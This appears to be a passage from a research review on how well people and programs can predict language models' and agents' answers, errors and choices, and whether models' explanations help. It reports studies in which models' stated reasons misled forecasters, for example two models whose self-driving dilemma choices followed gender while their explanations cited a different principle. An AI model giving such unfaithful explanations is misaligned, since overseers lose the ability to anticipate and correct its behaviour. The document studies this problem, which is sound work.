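A chess engine chooses among a few dozen legal moves, has a rating, and plays positions like those in millions of recorded human games. Language models and the agents built on them have no equivalent features. A coding agent can write almost any command, so a forecaster has no fixed list of options to assign probabilities to. No single number measures a model's capability, since one model may be better than another at mathematics but worse at reading images. There is also no large record of people facing the same decisions, comparable to the human games Maia learned from. Cao and colleagues could train their models of human behavior only because they chose tasks that psychologists already give to people.

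Most researchers have therefore asked people to make the simpler prediction of whether a model will answer a question correctly. This is closer to predicting an outcome than predicting an action, but it has produced the most data.

### What people infer from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) made the first large measurement in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They studied the "human generalization function", their term for a person's belief that a model will answer one question correctly after seeing how it answered another. Participants read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw a model's answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these examples, with questions from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles.

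Most random pairs of questions didn't change anybody's mind, so the researchers used the early responses to find pairs that would. They then trained BERT, a small Google language model from 2018, to predict when people would revise their beliefs. Given one pair that changed people's minds and one that didn't, BERT picked out the first about 81 percent of the time. GPT-4, given ten examples, did so 64 percent of the time. BERT models people's responses here, as Maia does in chess, and its higher score suggests that the most capable language model isn't necessarily the best stand-in for a human forecaster.

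BERT's predictions suggest that people learn more from a model's failures than from its successes. Across 10,000 random pairs of questions, BERT gave an average probability of 46 percent that people would revise their belief after a wrong answer, and 32 percent after a right one. When a model gets an easy question about colours wrong, people also become less confident in its ability to answer chemistry questions, but a correct answer raises their confidence only a little.

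These inferences can make a more capable model less accurate in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. A user who understands the first model's limits asks it only arithmetic questions, and it is always right. The same user sees the second model succeed at multivariable calculus, assumes it can do single-variable calculus, which is easier, and asks it all three kinds of question. If the three kinds are equally common, the second model is wrong a third of the time.

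To look for this effect in real models, the researchers combined BERT's estimates of people's beliefs with the models' actual answers. If *b* is the believed probability of a right answer, the score is

[sum of *b* over right answers + α × sum of (1 − *b*) over wrong answers] / [number right + α × number wrong].

A larger α means a larger penalty for misplaced trust. Each value of α corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when their confidence is at least α/(1 + α), so α is 1 for a threshold of 50 percent and 99 for a threshold of 99 percent. The table shows four of the eight models.

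| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models when mistakes mattered little and worst when they mattered most. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence.

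The reversal is small, however. At the 99 percent threshold, nearly all the weight falls on the questions a model got wrong, so the score is roughly people's average doubt that the model would get those questions right. People would have given GPT-4's wrong answers about a 62 percent chance of being right, and Alpaca's about 61 percent. These figures come from only 500 sampled pairs of questions, so chance could explain much of the gap. People would have trusted every model too much on the questions it got wrong, which is more striking than the difference between models.

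The improvement at the 50 percent threshold is also weaker evidence than it looks. A forecaster who gave every answer a 60 percent chance of being right would score 0.47 on a model with 35 percent accuracy and 0.57 on one with 85 percent. Scores can therefore rise with capability even if people learn nothing about where models fail.

All the models in the comparison date from 2023 or earlier, and participants saw only one answer from a model they could not identify. No one appears to have repeated the comparison with models from 2025 or 2026.

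### Do errors fall where people expect them?

People could forecast a model's errors reasonably well if the model failed mainly on questions they find hard. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested this with 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The questions covered addition, anagrams, the locations of cities, science and reformatting text. The researchers used a survey to place all the questions on one difficulty scale from 0 to 100, which estimates how often people expect an average person to fail.

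The models' accuracy fell as questions got harder for people. But they also made mistakes on the easiest questions, so there was almost no difficulty range where users could safely stop checking the answers. GPT-4 came closest to an exception on easy science questions. It improved on GPT-3.5 mainly in medium and hard questions, which widened the mismatch with people's expectations.

The kind of failure changed too. Early models often gave no usable answer, which made the failure obvious, while later ones more often gave a plausible wrong answer. In a second survey, people checking the models' outputs reliably caught wrong answers only on easy additions and many of the anagrams.

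Zhou and colleagues point out that early models were highly predictable at addition, because they nearly always failed and nobody used them for it. If a forecaster knows only a model's overall accuracy, the best strategy is to predict success whenever that accuracy is above 50 percent and failure otherwise. These forecasts are least accurate for a model that is right half the time, and they improve as the model's accuracy approaches 0 or 100 percent. As capability grows, it should therefore become harder and then easier to predict whether a model will be correct, whereas the copying argument suggests that the predictability of chess moves rises and then falls.

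Newer models are far along the rising part on some tests. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* (Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models with students on 24 exams. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 99.63 percent of the text-only questions in the first-stage exams correctly, while students averaged 71 percent. Someone who always predicted a correct answer from Gemini would have been wrong about 12 times in 3,227.

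Those few errors are the ones a supervisor most needs to foresee, and how hard students find a question is a poor guide to them. The correlation between a question's difficulty for students and its difficulty for the models was 0.32 in the first-stage exams and 0.33 in the second. There were 93 first-stage questions that at least two of the leading models missed, but only 12 of these were among the 128 that students found hardest. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about four, so student difficulty helps only a little in predicting the models' errors.

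Images were a better clue to the model's errors. Students made 1.24 times as many errors on first-stage questions with images as on those without, while the error rate of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.7 percent without images and 17.5 percent with them. People who judged the questions by how hard they found them would miss this difference, but anyone who had learned how the model handles images could allow for it. Cirkel and colleagues measured the students' mistakes but not their forecasts of the model's, so the study does not show how many people would have allowed for it.

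Other recent studies have found similar mismatches. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) altered well-known puzzles to make the answers trivial. Reasoning models of the time excelled at the originals but tended to fail the easy versions, apparently because they had memorised the originals. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), seven assistants failed 13 to 17 percent of the questions about the EU's AI Act that an annotator considered easy, depending on how strict the grading was.

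*Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) identified one cause in Japanese quizzes, where language models did much worse when the answer had no Wikipedia entry, while people were hardly affected. Programs can learn such patterns from examples. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes earlier work in which a trained predictor forecast models' success across more than 100 tasks better than the models' own confidence did.

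Evidence also suggests that people and models share some weaknesses. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), changing one word in an everyday problem about cause and effect led people and 46 open-weight models to make similar mistakes. A person who makes the same mistake as a model can predict its answer by giving their own, but will wrongly expect that answer to be correct.

### Predicting what a model will choose

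Many decisions have no correct answer, so the forecaster has to predict the choice itself. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) ran one of the few direct tests. They asked 300 Americans to make choices in nine economic problems, such as how much of 100 tokens to bet on a gamble or give to a stranger. The participants then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on a user's behalf in those nine problems and a tenth. They saw the chatbot's instructions and earned a bonus for each prediction within 10 percent of the average choice of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

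In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals also tended to predict that the AI would choose as they had. The researchers describe these tendencies with a formula:

predicted AI choice = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + *r* × (AI's choice − average human choice).

A perfect forecaster has ρ = 0 and *r* = 1. Suppose people give away 30 tokens on average and the AI gives 50. A forecaster who would give 10 tokens and has ρ = 0.5 and *r* = 0.25 predicts 5 + 15 + 5 = 25 tokens, half of what the AI gives.

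He and colleagues found no evidence that regular AI users predicted GPT-4o more accurately than other participants or projected their own choices onto it much less. Participants received no feedback, so the experiment doesn't show whether people could learn to predict a particular model with practice. In a follow-up, 300 other people predicted the choices of human participants. They projected their own choices about as strongly but were substantially more accurate, because people resemble one another more than GPT-4o resembles them.

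Models of human behavior like Maia predict what people would do themselves, rather than what they expect a machine to do. In these economic problems, people's own choices were similar to the choices they expected from GPT-4o, so a model of human choices would have predicted those expectations fairly well.

He and colleagues also show how a better AI can leave such a forecaster worse off. Suppose a user's default choice results in a loss of 1, finding a better one takes too much effort, and the AI's loss is the square of its distance from what the user wants. The user perceives only half of that distance. If the AI is 2.1 units off, the user expects a loss of 1.05², or about 1.10, and sensibly keeps the default. If an update reduces the distance to 1.9 units, the user expects a loss of about 0.90 and hands over the decision, but the actual loss is 3.61. As in the calculus example, the improvement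 does harm because it leads someone to rely on the AI too soon.

### An agent's forecast of its own failures

People might not need to predict an agent's failures if the agent could flag them. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use "predictability" to mean whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success, rather than whether a person can say what the agent will do. They compared 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on four dimensions, including predictability, using 12 metrics in total. The agents attempted each task five times, across 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench.

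| Dimension | What the metrics capture | Pattern in newer or larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, mix of actions, order of actions and cost | Outcome consistency still low; smaller models often at least as consistent as larger ones |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Most models already near the maximum for failures and formats; modest gains for rewording |
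| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score | Calibration clearly better; discrimination better on τ-bench but flat or worse on GAIA |
| Safety | How often agents break rules, and how serious the violations are | Markedly fewer violations |

An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds in about 80 percent of the tasks for which it reports 80 percent confidence. Its discrimination is good if it reports more confidence in the tasks it completes than in those it fails. An agent that succeeds in 80 percent of its tasks and reports 80 percent confidence every time has perfect calibration, but its reports don't help people find the failures. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is 1 minus the average squared gap between the confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), which gives this agent 0.84.

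Better calibration is therefore of limited use to a supervisor unless discrimination also improves. Rabanser and colleagues also asked the agents how confident they were only after the work was done. That report can help someone decide whether to check the work, but it comes too late to prevent a bad action.

The consistency metrics are more relevant to how well people can predict an agent, because nobody can reliably forecast behaviour that changes from one run to the next. If *p* is the share of runs in which an agent completes a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)², and the overall score is the average across tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1 on it. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and even a forecaster who knows that rate will mispredict about one run in five.

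Agents were much more consistent in which kinds of action they took than in the order they took them. If one run goes search, open, edit, test and another goes search, edit, open, test, the mix of actions is identical, so the score for mix is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two substitutions in four steps, so the score for order is 0.5. A supervisor may therefore be able to predict that an agent will edit a file at some point, but not what it will do next.

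The researchers set sampling randomness to zero wherever the provider allowed it, so agents may vary more in ordinary use. They also used only one software setup for each benchmark. Still, overall reliability improved only slightly over two years, while accuracy rose substantially.

### Errors that change from run to run

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied the same kind of variation in wrong answers. They ran each model many times on the same question, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

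error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. The paper's measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error. It is 0 for a model that answers B every time when the correct answer is C, and 1 for a model that is right on average, with errors that come entirely from scatter.

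No forecaster can remove the scatter, just as none can remove the agent's randomness from log loss. But bias can be predicted, because someone who has seen the model answer B before can expect it to do so again, even if B is wrong.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. The clearest result was that errors were more incoherent on questions that drew longer reasoning or more actions. Such questions tend to be harder, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still more incoherent, though about equally accurate.

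Results by model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors on easy general-knowledge questions became more coherent. On the hardest questions, coherence stayed level or fell, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error.

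Higher incoherence, meaning a larger share of error that comes from variance, doesn't by itself make a model harder to predict. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.40, of which 0.10 is variance, and a large one has an error of 0.05, of which 0.04 is variance. Incoherence rises from 25 to 80 percent, but the variance of the large model's answers is less than half that of the small model's. A forecaster should therefore look at the amount of variance before its share.

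In a forum post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM makes the related objection that a model with tiny errors could count as highly incoherent and still pursue a harmful goal effectively. RobertM also points out that incoherence in Google's Gemma 3 models fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* argues that the experiments on reasoning length don't establish the paper's conclusion. Even the comparison within a question leaves it unclear whether long reasoning causes the scatter, since a model may reason longer because it is already unsure.

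Members of the research team replied in the comments on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. They agreed that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion and revised their blog post about the work. One of them suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. They stood by the link between incoherence and task length, and by the claim that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more coherent.

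A supervisor who has watched an agent fail at a long, difficult task may still be unable to predict how it will fail next time. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers reduces variance in proportion to their number, but an agent whose actions change the world can seldom do this, because it can't go back and try again.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have asked people to predict an agent's next action at several levels of capability. The closest is *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), in which people watched three complete examples of an agent moving around a simple grid, plus its first 19 actions in a new episode, then predicted its next five steps. But the agents followed scripts the researchers had written, so they did not represent increasing levels of capability.

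Machine forecasters have made more progress on realistic tasks. *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026) trains agents to predict their own actions in simulated homes, online shops and customer-service conversations. The method cuts off a record of a task partway through, asks the agent to list its next few actions, and trains it on the ones it actually took. Researchers could show people similar partial records from weak and strong agents and score their forecasts against what the agents did next.

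## Do a model's explanations make its choices easier to predict?

Users can ask a language model why it gave an answer, which they can't do with a chess engine that shows only its moves. If the explanation describes how the model decides, it should help users predict the model's later choices. Simulatability is how accurately an observer can predict a model's outputs. Comparing predictions based on the model's behaviour alone with predictions based on both its behaviour and its explanation shows how much the explanation helps.

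Many early tests asked observers to predict the same output that the explanation was about. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, point out that such an explanation may contain the answer. Counterfactual simulatability avoids this by showing the observer a question and the model's answer, then asking them to predict the model's answer to a related question. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, the observer should expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. The prediction is right if the model does so, even though penguins can't fly.

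Chen and colleagues ran the first test of this kind on free-form explanations, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one case, GPT-4 said that a bacon sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork, but then said that pork belly is not hard to find there. When an explanation implied a yes-or-no answer to the new question, the model gave that answer about 80 percent of the time. Explanations that people found more accurate and coherent did not predict the model's answers any better, so training a model to write explanations people like may not make it more predictable. The test had no condition without explanations, so the 80 percent includes answers that observers could have predicted without them.

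### Eighteen models, with and without explanations

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) added the missing comparison. They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on questions with two possible answers. In six of the seven datasets, the model uses a person's record to predict, for example, whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. The seventh consists of dilemmas about self-driving cars.

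For each record, the researchers found another in the same dataset that differed in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure. This gave 7,000 pairs of questions, including pairs of similar dilemmas. Five language models, four of them also among the 18, then served as forecasters. Each received both questions and a model's answer to the first, and predicted that model's answer to the second, once without the model's explanation and once with it.

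The main measure is normalized simulatability gain:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise accuracy from 0.75 to 0.80, the score is 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.20, so they remove a fifth of the forecaster's errors. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative score means explanations make predictions worse.

The table shows the smallest and largest models in the Qwen and Gemma families and two from each of the other families. All figures are percentages, and the accuracies are averages over the five forecasters.

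| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five forecasters wrong with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 35.6 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8 | 70.1 | 17.5 | 12.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5 | 79.5 | 32.8 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0 | 79.5 | 26.8 | 8.8 |
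| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6 | 82.4 | 30.8 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 | 7.8 |

Explanations made every model's choices easier to predict, with an NSG between 11 and 37 percent. NSG divides the gain in accuracy by the room left for improvement, so it can rank models differently than the gain alone. Explanations from Claude Haiku 4.5 raised accuracy by slightly more points than those from Claude Opus 4.5, but Opus has the higher NSG because its choices were easier to predict without explanations.

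No forecaster could have reached an NSG of 100 percent, since the models sometimes answer the same question differently. Mayne and colleagues had two models answer the questions many times and calculated that a forecaster who always predicted the most common answer would score 78 percent for Qwen 3 32B and 91 percent for Gemma 3 27B. The explanations therefore provided a bit under half of the possible improvement for Qwen and about two fifths for Gemma.

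The benefit also depends heavily on the subject. Average NSG was 43 percent for questions about diabetes but only 6 percent for the self-driving car dilemmas, where explanations from every Gemma model made predictions worse. NSG on the dilemmas was −30 percent for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma.

### When an explanation misleads every forecaster

For the models in the table, all five forecasters were wrong in 6 to 15 percent of cases despite having the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call the explanations in these cases highly misleading. Their definition can include cases that the forecasters would also have got wrong without the explanation, so these percentages are probably an upper limit on how often the explanations caused the errors.

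One of the dilemmas shows how an explanation can mislead. A car with failed brakes can continue into a barrier, killing the four men in the car, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into people. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, although anyone who believed its explanation would have predicted that it would continue again. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same switch. Both models' choices killed the men in both versions, which suggests that gender mattered and the stated principle did not, although single answers can't rule out chance.

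The researchers suggest that explanations are misleading mostly because models have trouble describing how they use the features most relevant to the task. Concealed prejudice doesn't seem to be the usual cause. In the income questions, changing a person's education raised the risk of a misleading explanation by 60 percent, while changing their race, sex or age did not raise it.

### Does predictability change with capability?

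In the Qwen 3 family, NSG rises with every increase in model size, from 11 percent at 0.6 billion parameters to 36 percent at 32 billion. It also tends to rise with size in Gemma 3, though less consistently. The proprietary models show no clear trend, and Gemini 3 Flash, for example, scores higher than the larger Gemini 3 Pro. More time to reason raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score only slightly and made no difference for GPT-5.2. Very weak models seem to explain themselves badly, but past a modest level of capability, more capable models don't reliably give better explanations.

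The accuracy without explanations is closer to a predictability curve, because it measures how well forecasters predict a model from one example of its behaviour. It follows a similar pattern. The smallest Qwen and Gemma models are the hardest to predict, at 64 to 66 percent, while all the models in those families with at least 8 billion parameters score between 71 and 73 percent. The proprietary models range from 69 to 75 percent. Within the Claude family, accuracy rises slightly with size, from 72.0 to 72.5 to 74.0 percent. These results give no evidence that the more capable models are harder to predict.

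However, these questions are unlikely to show such an effect. None of the models averaged more than about 68 percent correct on the six datasets with known answers, so the test contains nothing like AlphaZero's deep moves. The smallest Qwen model's low score is also partly due to the forecasters' unfamiliarity with it. It gave the same answer to almost every question in a dataset, so someone who had watched it for a while could have predicted it easily, but the forecasters saw only one answer at a time.

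### People gain much less than programs do

All the forecasters in that study were language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a comparable test with 28 people. They took 50 yes-or-no questions, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", and changed each in seven ways. Language models wrote three of the new versions as related questions, and the other four followed fixed rules, such as replacing "all" with "some". Participants saw GPT-4's answer to the original, predicted its answer to the new version and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They were told to predict the answer of a "robot" rather than give their own.

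| How the question changed | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| An assumption reversed | 36% | 40% |
| A key word replaced | 76% | 80% |
| A quantity word changed | 82% | 84% |
| Relevant facts added | 76% | 82% |
| All | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The overall gain of two points is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. On the scale Mayne and colleagues use, the gain is an NSG of about 5 percent, less than half their worst model's. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38. Schuff and colleagues likewise found that changing how they presented a program could make people feel better at predicting it without making them more accurate.

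The reasons participants wrote down show when an explanation is useful. One explanation mentioned programs that give free or cheaper school lunches to eligible students. A participant applied that eligibility condition to a question about who is guaranteed lunch and correctly predicted the model's answer. Explanations helped less when the new question changed a condition that the explanation hadn't covered. Some explanations misled participants. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly inferred that the model would also call police work dangerous.

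Hong and Roth gave the same kind of task to two language models acting as judges. Explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 31 points and the stronger judge's by about 15, averaged over explanations from three models. Part of that gain may come from the rules, which let the judges conclude that they had too little information to predict an answer but required people to guess. Without explanations, the weaker judge got only 40.5 percent of the questions with added facts right, which is worse than chance, so it probably declined to answer many of them. An explanation that leads a judge to guess instead of declining raises its score even if the explanation reveals little about the model.

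The judge's predictions matched people's 60 percent of the time without explanations and 59 percent with them. Unrelated guesses would match about half the time. Earlier evidence for using language models in place of people showed stronger agreement. Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On factual questions, the kappa between GPT-4 and people was 0.49, about the same as between people (0.50). By comparison, a 60 percent match is a kappa of only 0.2 if yes and no are equally common.

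The two results are compatible because the tasks differed. Chen and colleagues told people to work out what the explanation logically implied, to make their judgements less subjective. A language model can do this in much the same way as a person and still predict poorly what people would expect without that instruction. People also agreed with each other much less on a second task, choosing the better of two replies (kappa 0.27).

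### Can a forecaster ignore the explanation?

A language model may be able to predict another model's choices without an explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used language models to predict the outputs of small text classifiers, such as one that infers people's professions from their biographies. They found that the language models could do well by classifying the text themselves.

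By design, the classifier was right on half of the test items and wrong on the other half, so a forecaster that always gave the correct label would score 50 percent. But on several datasets, forecasters scored above 70 percent when they were given only the task and the category names, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour. This required matching the classifier's answer on more than 40 percent of its errors. The forecasters may simply have tended to make the same mistakes as the classifier, much as the language models in Goel and colleagues' study shared mistakes.

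Explanations changed the predictions only slightly, even when the explanations differed greatly in quality. For one set of biographies, one method explained the category "dentist" with terms such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another used "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against it. Forecasters scored 71 percent on average with either method. Explicitly telling them to simulate the classifier generally lowered their scores.

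Replacing the category names with labels such as "Class 1" stops forecasters from answering directly, but then an explanation can help just by revealing which category each label stands for. Poché and colleagues tested a deliberately useless explanation that only named the category the classifier had chosen, and it beat every real explanation method for this reason. Their forecasters had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger forecasters may make better use of explanations.

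Mayne and colleagues use a baseline that addresses part of this objection. A forecaster that ignores the explanation and gives its own answer to the question will do equally well with or without it, so its NSG will be zero. Shared habits alone therefore can't produce a positive NSG. They can still inflate accuracy without explanations, which makes the comparison between weak and strong models less reliable. If larger models answer more like the forecasters do, they will look more predictable for that reason alone.

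A positive gain also doesn't show that the explanation revealed how the model decides. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. For the top GPT-5 models, NSG fell from 35.9 to 31.7 percent, and the other families lost between 1.7 and 3.0 points. About nine tenths of the benefit therefore remained. The forecasters seem to have benefited mostly from a sensible account of why someone might give that answer.

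The remaining tenth can still decide individual cases. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave, GPT-5.2 mainly because she had joined recently and Sonnet because her pay was low for her age and education. In the changed version, she had more education and had been there longer. GPT-5.2 switched to predicting that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five forecasters predicted each model's answer correctly from its own explanation and wrongly from the other model's.

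Explanations helped partly by reducing false predictions of change. When the model's answer stayed the same, the forecasting programs wrongly predicted a change in 17 to 39 percent of cases without the explanation and in 12 to 20 percent with it. The two most accurate forecasters gained only about 5 points from explanations, compared with 11 or 12 for the others. Hong and Roth's participants often made the opposite error of assuming that the model would repeat its first answer. Explanations that mainly reduce false predictions of change may do little for people who make that error.

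### Reasoning written before the answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), a follow-up that used a language model as the forecaster, found that this reasoning improved predictions much more than explanations written after the answer. Three models answered questions about short passages, and the forecaster predicted their answers to other questions about the same passage. Step-by-step reasoning raised the share of exact matches by 18 to 24 points, while explanations written after the answer raised it by 3 to 4.

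Much of that reasoning helped because it contained information about the passage. In one case, it included the fact that the passage did not mention an Office of Eastern Medicine. The next question was when that office was founded, so the forecaster could predict that the model would decline to answer. Llama 3's reasoning added 24 points when the forecaster was predicting Llama 3 and still added an average of 18 when it was predicting the other two models.

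Mayne and colleagues found the reverse for the Qwen 3 models, whose explanations to the user were more helpful than their private reasoning. The reasoning averaged 722 words, compared with 135 for the explanations, and the prompt had asked for the important factors only in the explanation. Anyone writing a rule that relies on readable reasoning for oversight would therefore have to consider whether the reasoning contains the relevant information and whether readers can find it.

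### Behaviour that nobody expected

A supervisor most needs an explanation when a model does something odd. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and tests possible causes by editing the prompt. For instance, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. After the system renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30, so the original names had apparently caused it.

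These experiments provide a harder forecasting test, in which the forecaster reads the conversation and predicts whether a proposed edit would change the model's behaviour. Given only the conversation and the edit, Claude Opus 4.8's forecasts for Gemma were correct about three quarters of the time. Three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or labelled features did not improve Claude's forecasts. One tool's descriptions stated the cause outright for fewer than 1 percent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

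Without training, models predicted their own answers poorly. Karvonen and colleagues added hints to questions, such as the user's opinion, and asked two Qwen models whether they would have answered differently without the hint. The smaller model nearly always answered yes and the larger one nearly always answered no, whether or not the hint had mattered. Training on tens of thousands of examples made both much better at these predictions. But when the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about one of the two, the other model predicted that model's behavior as well as it predicted its own. This was true whichever model the data described. The training had taught them how a model behaves, and there was no sign that either could use private knowledge of its own workings.

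The full explanations that the Qwen models were trained to write helped weak forecasters predict the effects of edits, but misled strong forecasters with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

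## What can distort the measurement, and how can a study correct for it?

A predictability curve can rise or fall even if capability has no effect on predictability. The forecaster may improve between measurements, the decisions may get harder, or researchers may run newer agents with different settings. Most of these problems can be corrected, but several corrections only work if researchers plan for them before collecting forecasts.

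### A new forecaster can bend the curve

Maia-3 predicts human moves correctly 5.5 percentage points more often than the original Maia on the same test positions. An engine's score could therefore change between 2020 and today even if the engine stayed the same.

When Carlson ran Maia-2 and Maia-3 on the same decisions from rapid games, the gap between their scores grew with the players' ratings, so researchers can't correct for it by subtracting the same amount from every score.

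| Players' rating | Moves predicted by Maia-2 | Moves predicted by Maia-3 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900–1200 | 48.7% | 52.1% | 3.4 |
| 1500–1800 | 51.3% | 55.1% | 3.8 |
| 2100–2300 | 51.8% | 58.8% | 7.0 |
| 2500–2800 | 52.0% | 61.2% | 9.2 |
| 2800 and above | 48.5% | 58.0% | 9.5 |

The strongest players look as hard to predict as the weakest when Maia-2 is the forecaster, but about six points easier when Maia-3 is. The same could happen with engines, so if a study scored weak engines with an old model and strong engines with a new one, the change of model could explain part of the curve's shape. Researchers can avoid this by scoring every agent with the same human model and keeping its weights fixed. They can adopt a better model later if they rescore all the earlier agents with it.

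Human forecasters improve with practice, so a study can't hold their skill fixed. The grandmasters who worked with Schut and colleagues found AlphaZero's move nearly twice as often after studying its calculations, although AlphaZero itself had not changed. The size of a player's improvement had no clear relation to their rating, so researchers can't use a forecaster's playing strength to estimate how much they will learn. If everybody predicts the weakest engine first and the strongest last, practice will make the strong engines look more predictable than they are. Showing each person the engines in a random order spreads the effect of practice evenly across the engines.

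### Easy, repeated and unfamiliar decisions

Forced decisions, where the agent has only one legal action, raise the agreement between forecasts and choices because every forecaster gets them right. If 10 of 100 decisions are forced and a forecaster gets half of the others right, agreement is 55 percent. If 30 are forced, it is 65 percent. Researchers can drop forced decisions, but obvious decisions, such as recapturing a piece in chess, are harder to define. It helps to report agreement separately for positions with one good move and positions with several.

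The share of obvious choices in a test affects forecasters' scores more than it affects comparisons between forecasters. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that the chess engines Maia and Leela both matched more human moves when one move was clearly best, but Maia's lead over Leela was about the same for obvious and non-obvious moves.

Repeated positions can also inflate a score, because a forecaster may remember the answer instead of predicting it. In one of Carlson's test sets, 35 percent of the decisions in the first ten plies also appeared in the training data, with the same player making the same move in the same position. After 20 plies, the figure was 0.7 percent. Removing these repeats made little difference to Carlson's results, but it could matter more for engines, because a deterministic engine that plays itself from the starting position will produce the same game every time.

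Positions from human games create the opposite risk, because they leave out the situations that a strong agent brings about. Testing each agent only in its own games doesn't solve this, since the agents then face different decisions. A study can separate the effect of the positions from the effect of how each agent chooses by also asking the weak agent what it would do in the strong agent's positions. Suppose a forecaster's average surprise is 2.0 bits for a weak engine and 2.5 bits for a strong one, each in its own games. If the average is 2.4 bits for the weak engine's choices in the strong engine's positions, then 0.4 of the 0.5-bit difference comes from the positions and only 0.1 from how the strong engine chooses. A supervisor has to cope with the whole difference, but strange situations and strange choices may need different remedies.

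### When competence looks like predictability

A forecaster who knows the right answer can predict any agent that finds it. Chance correction, as in CAPA, removes some of this effect, but it needs a correct answer for every decision.

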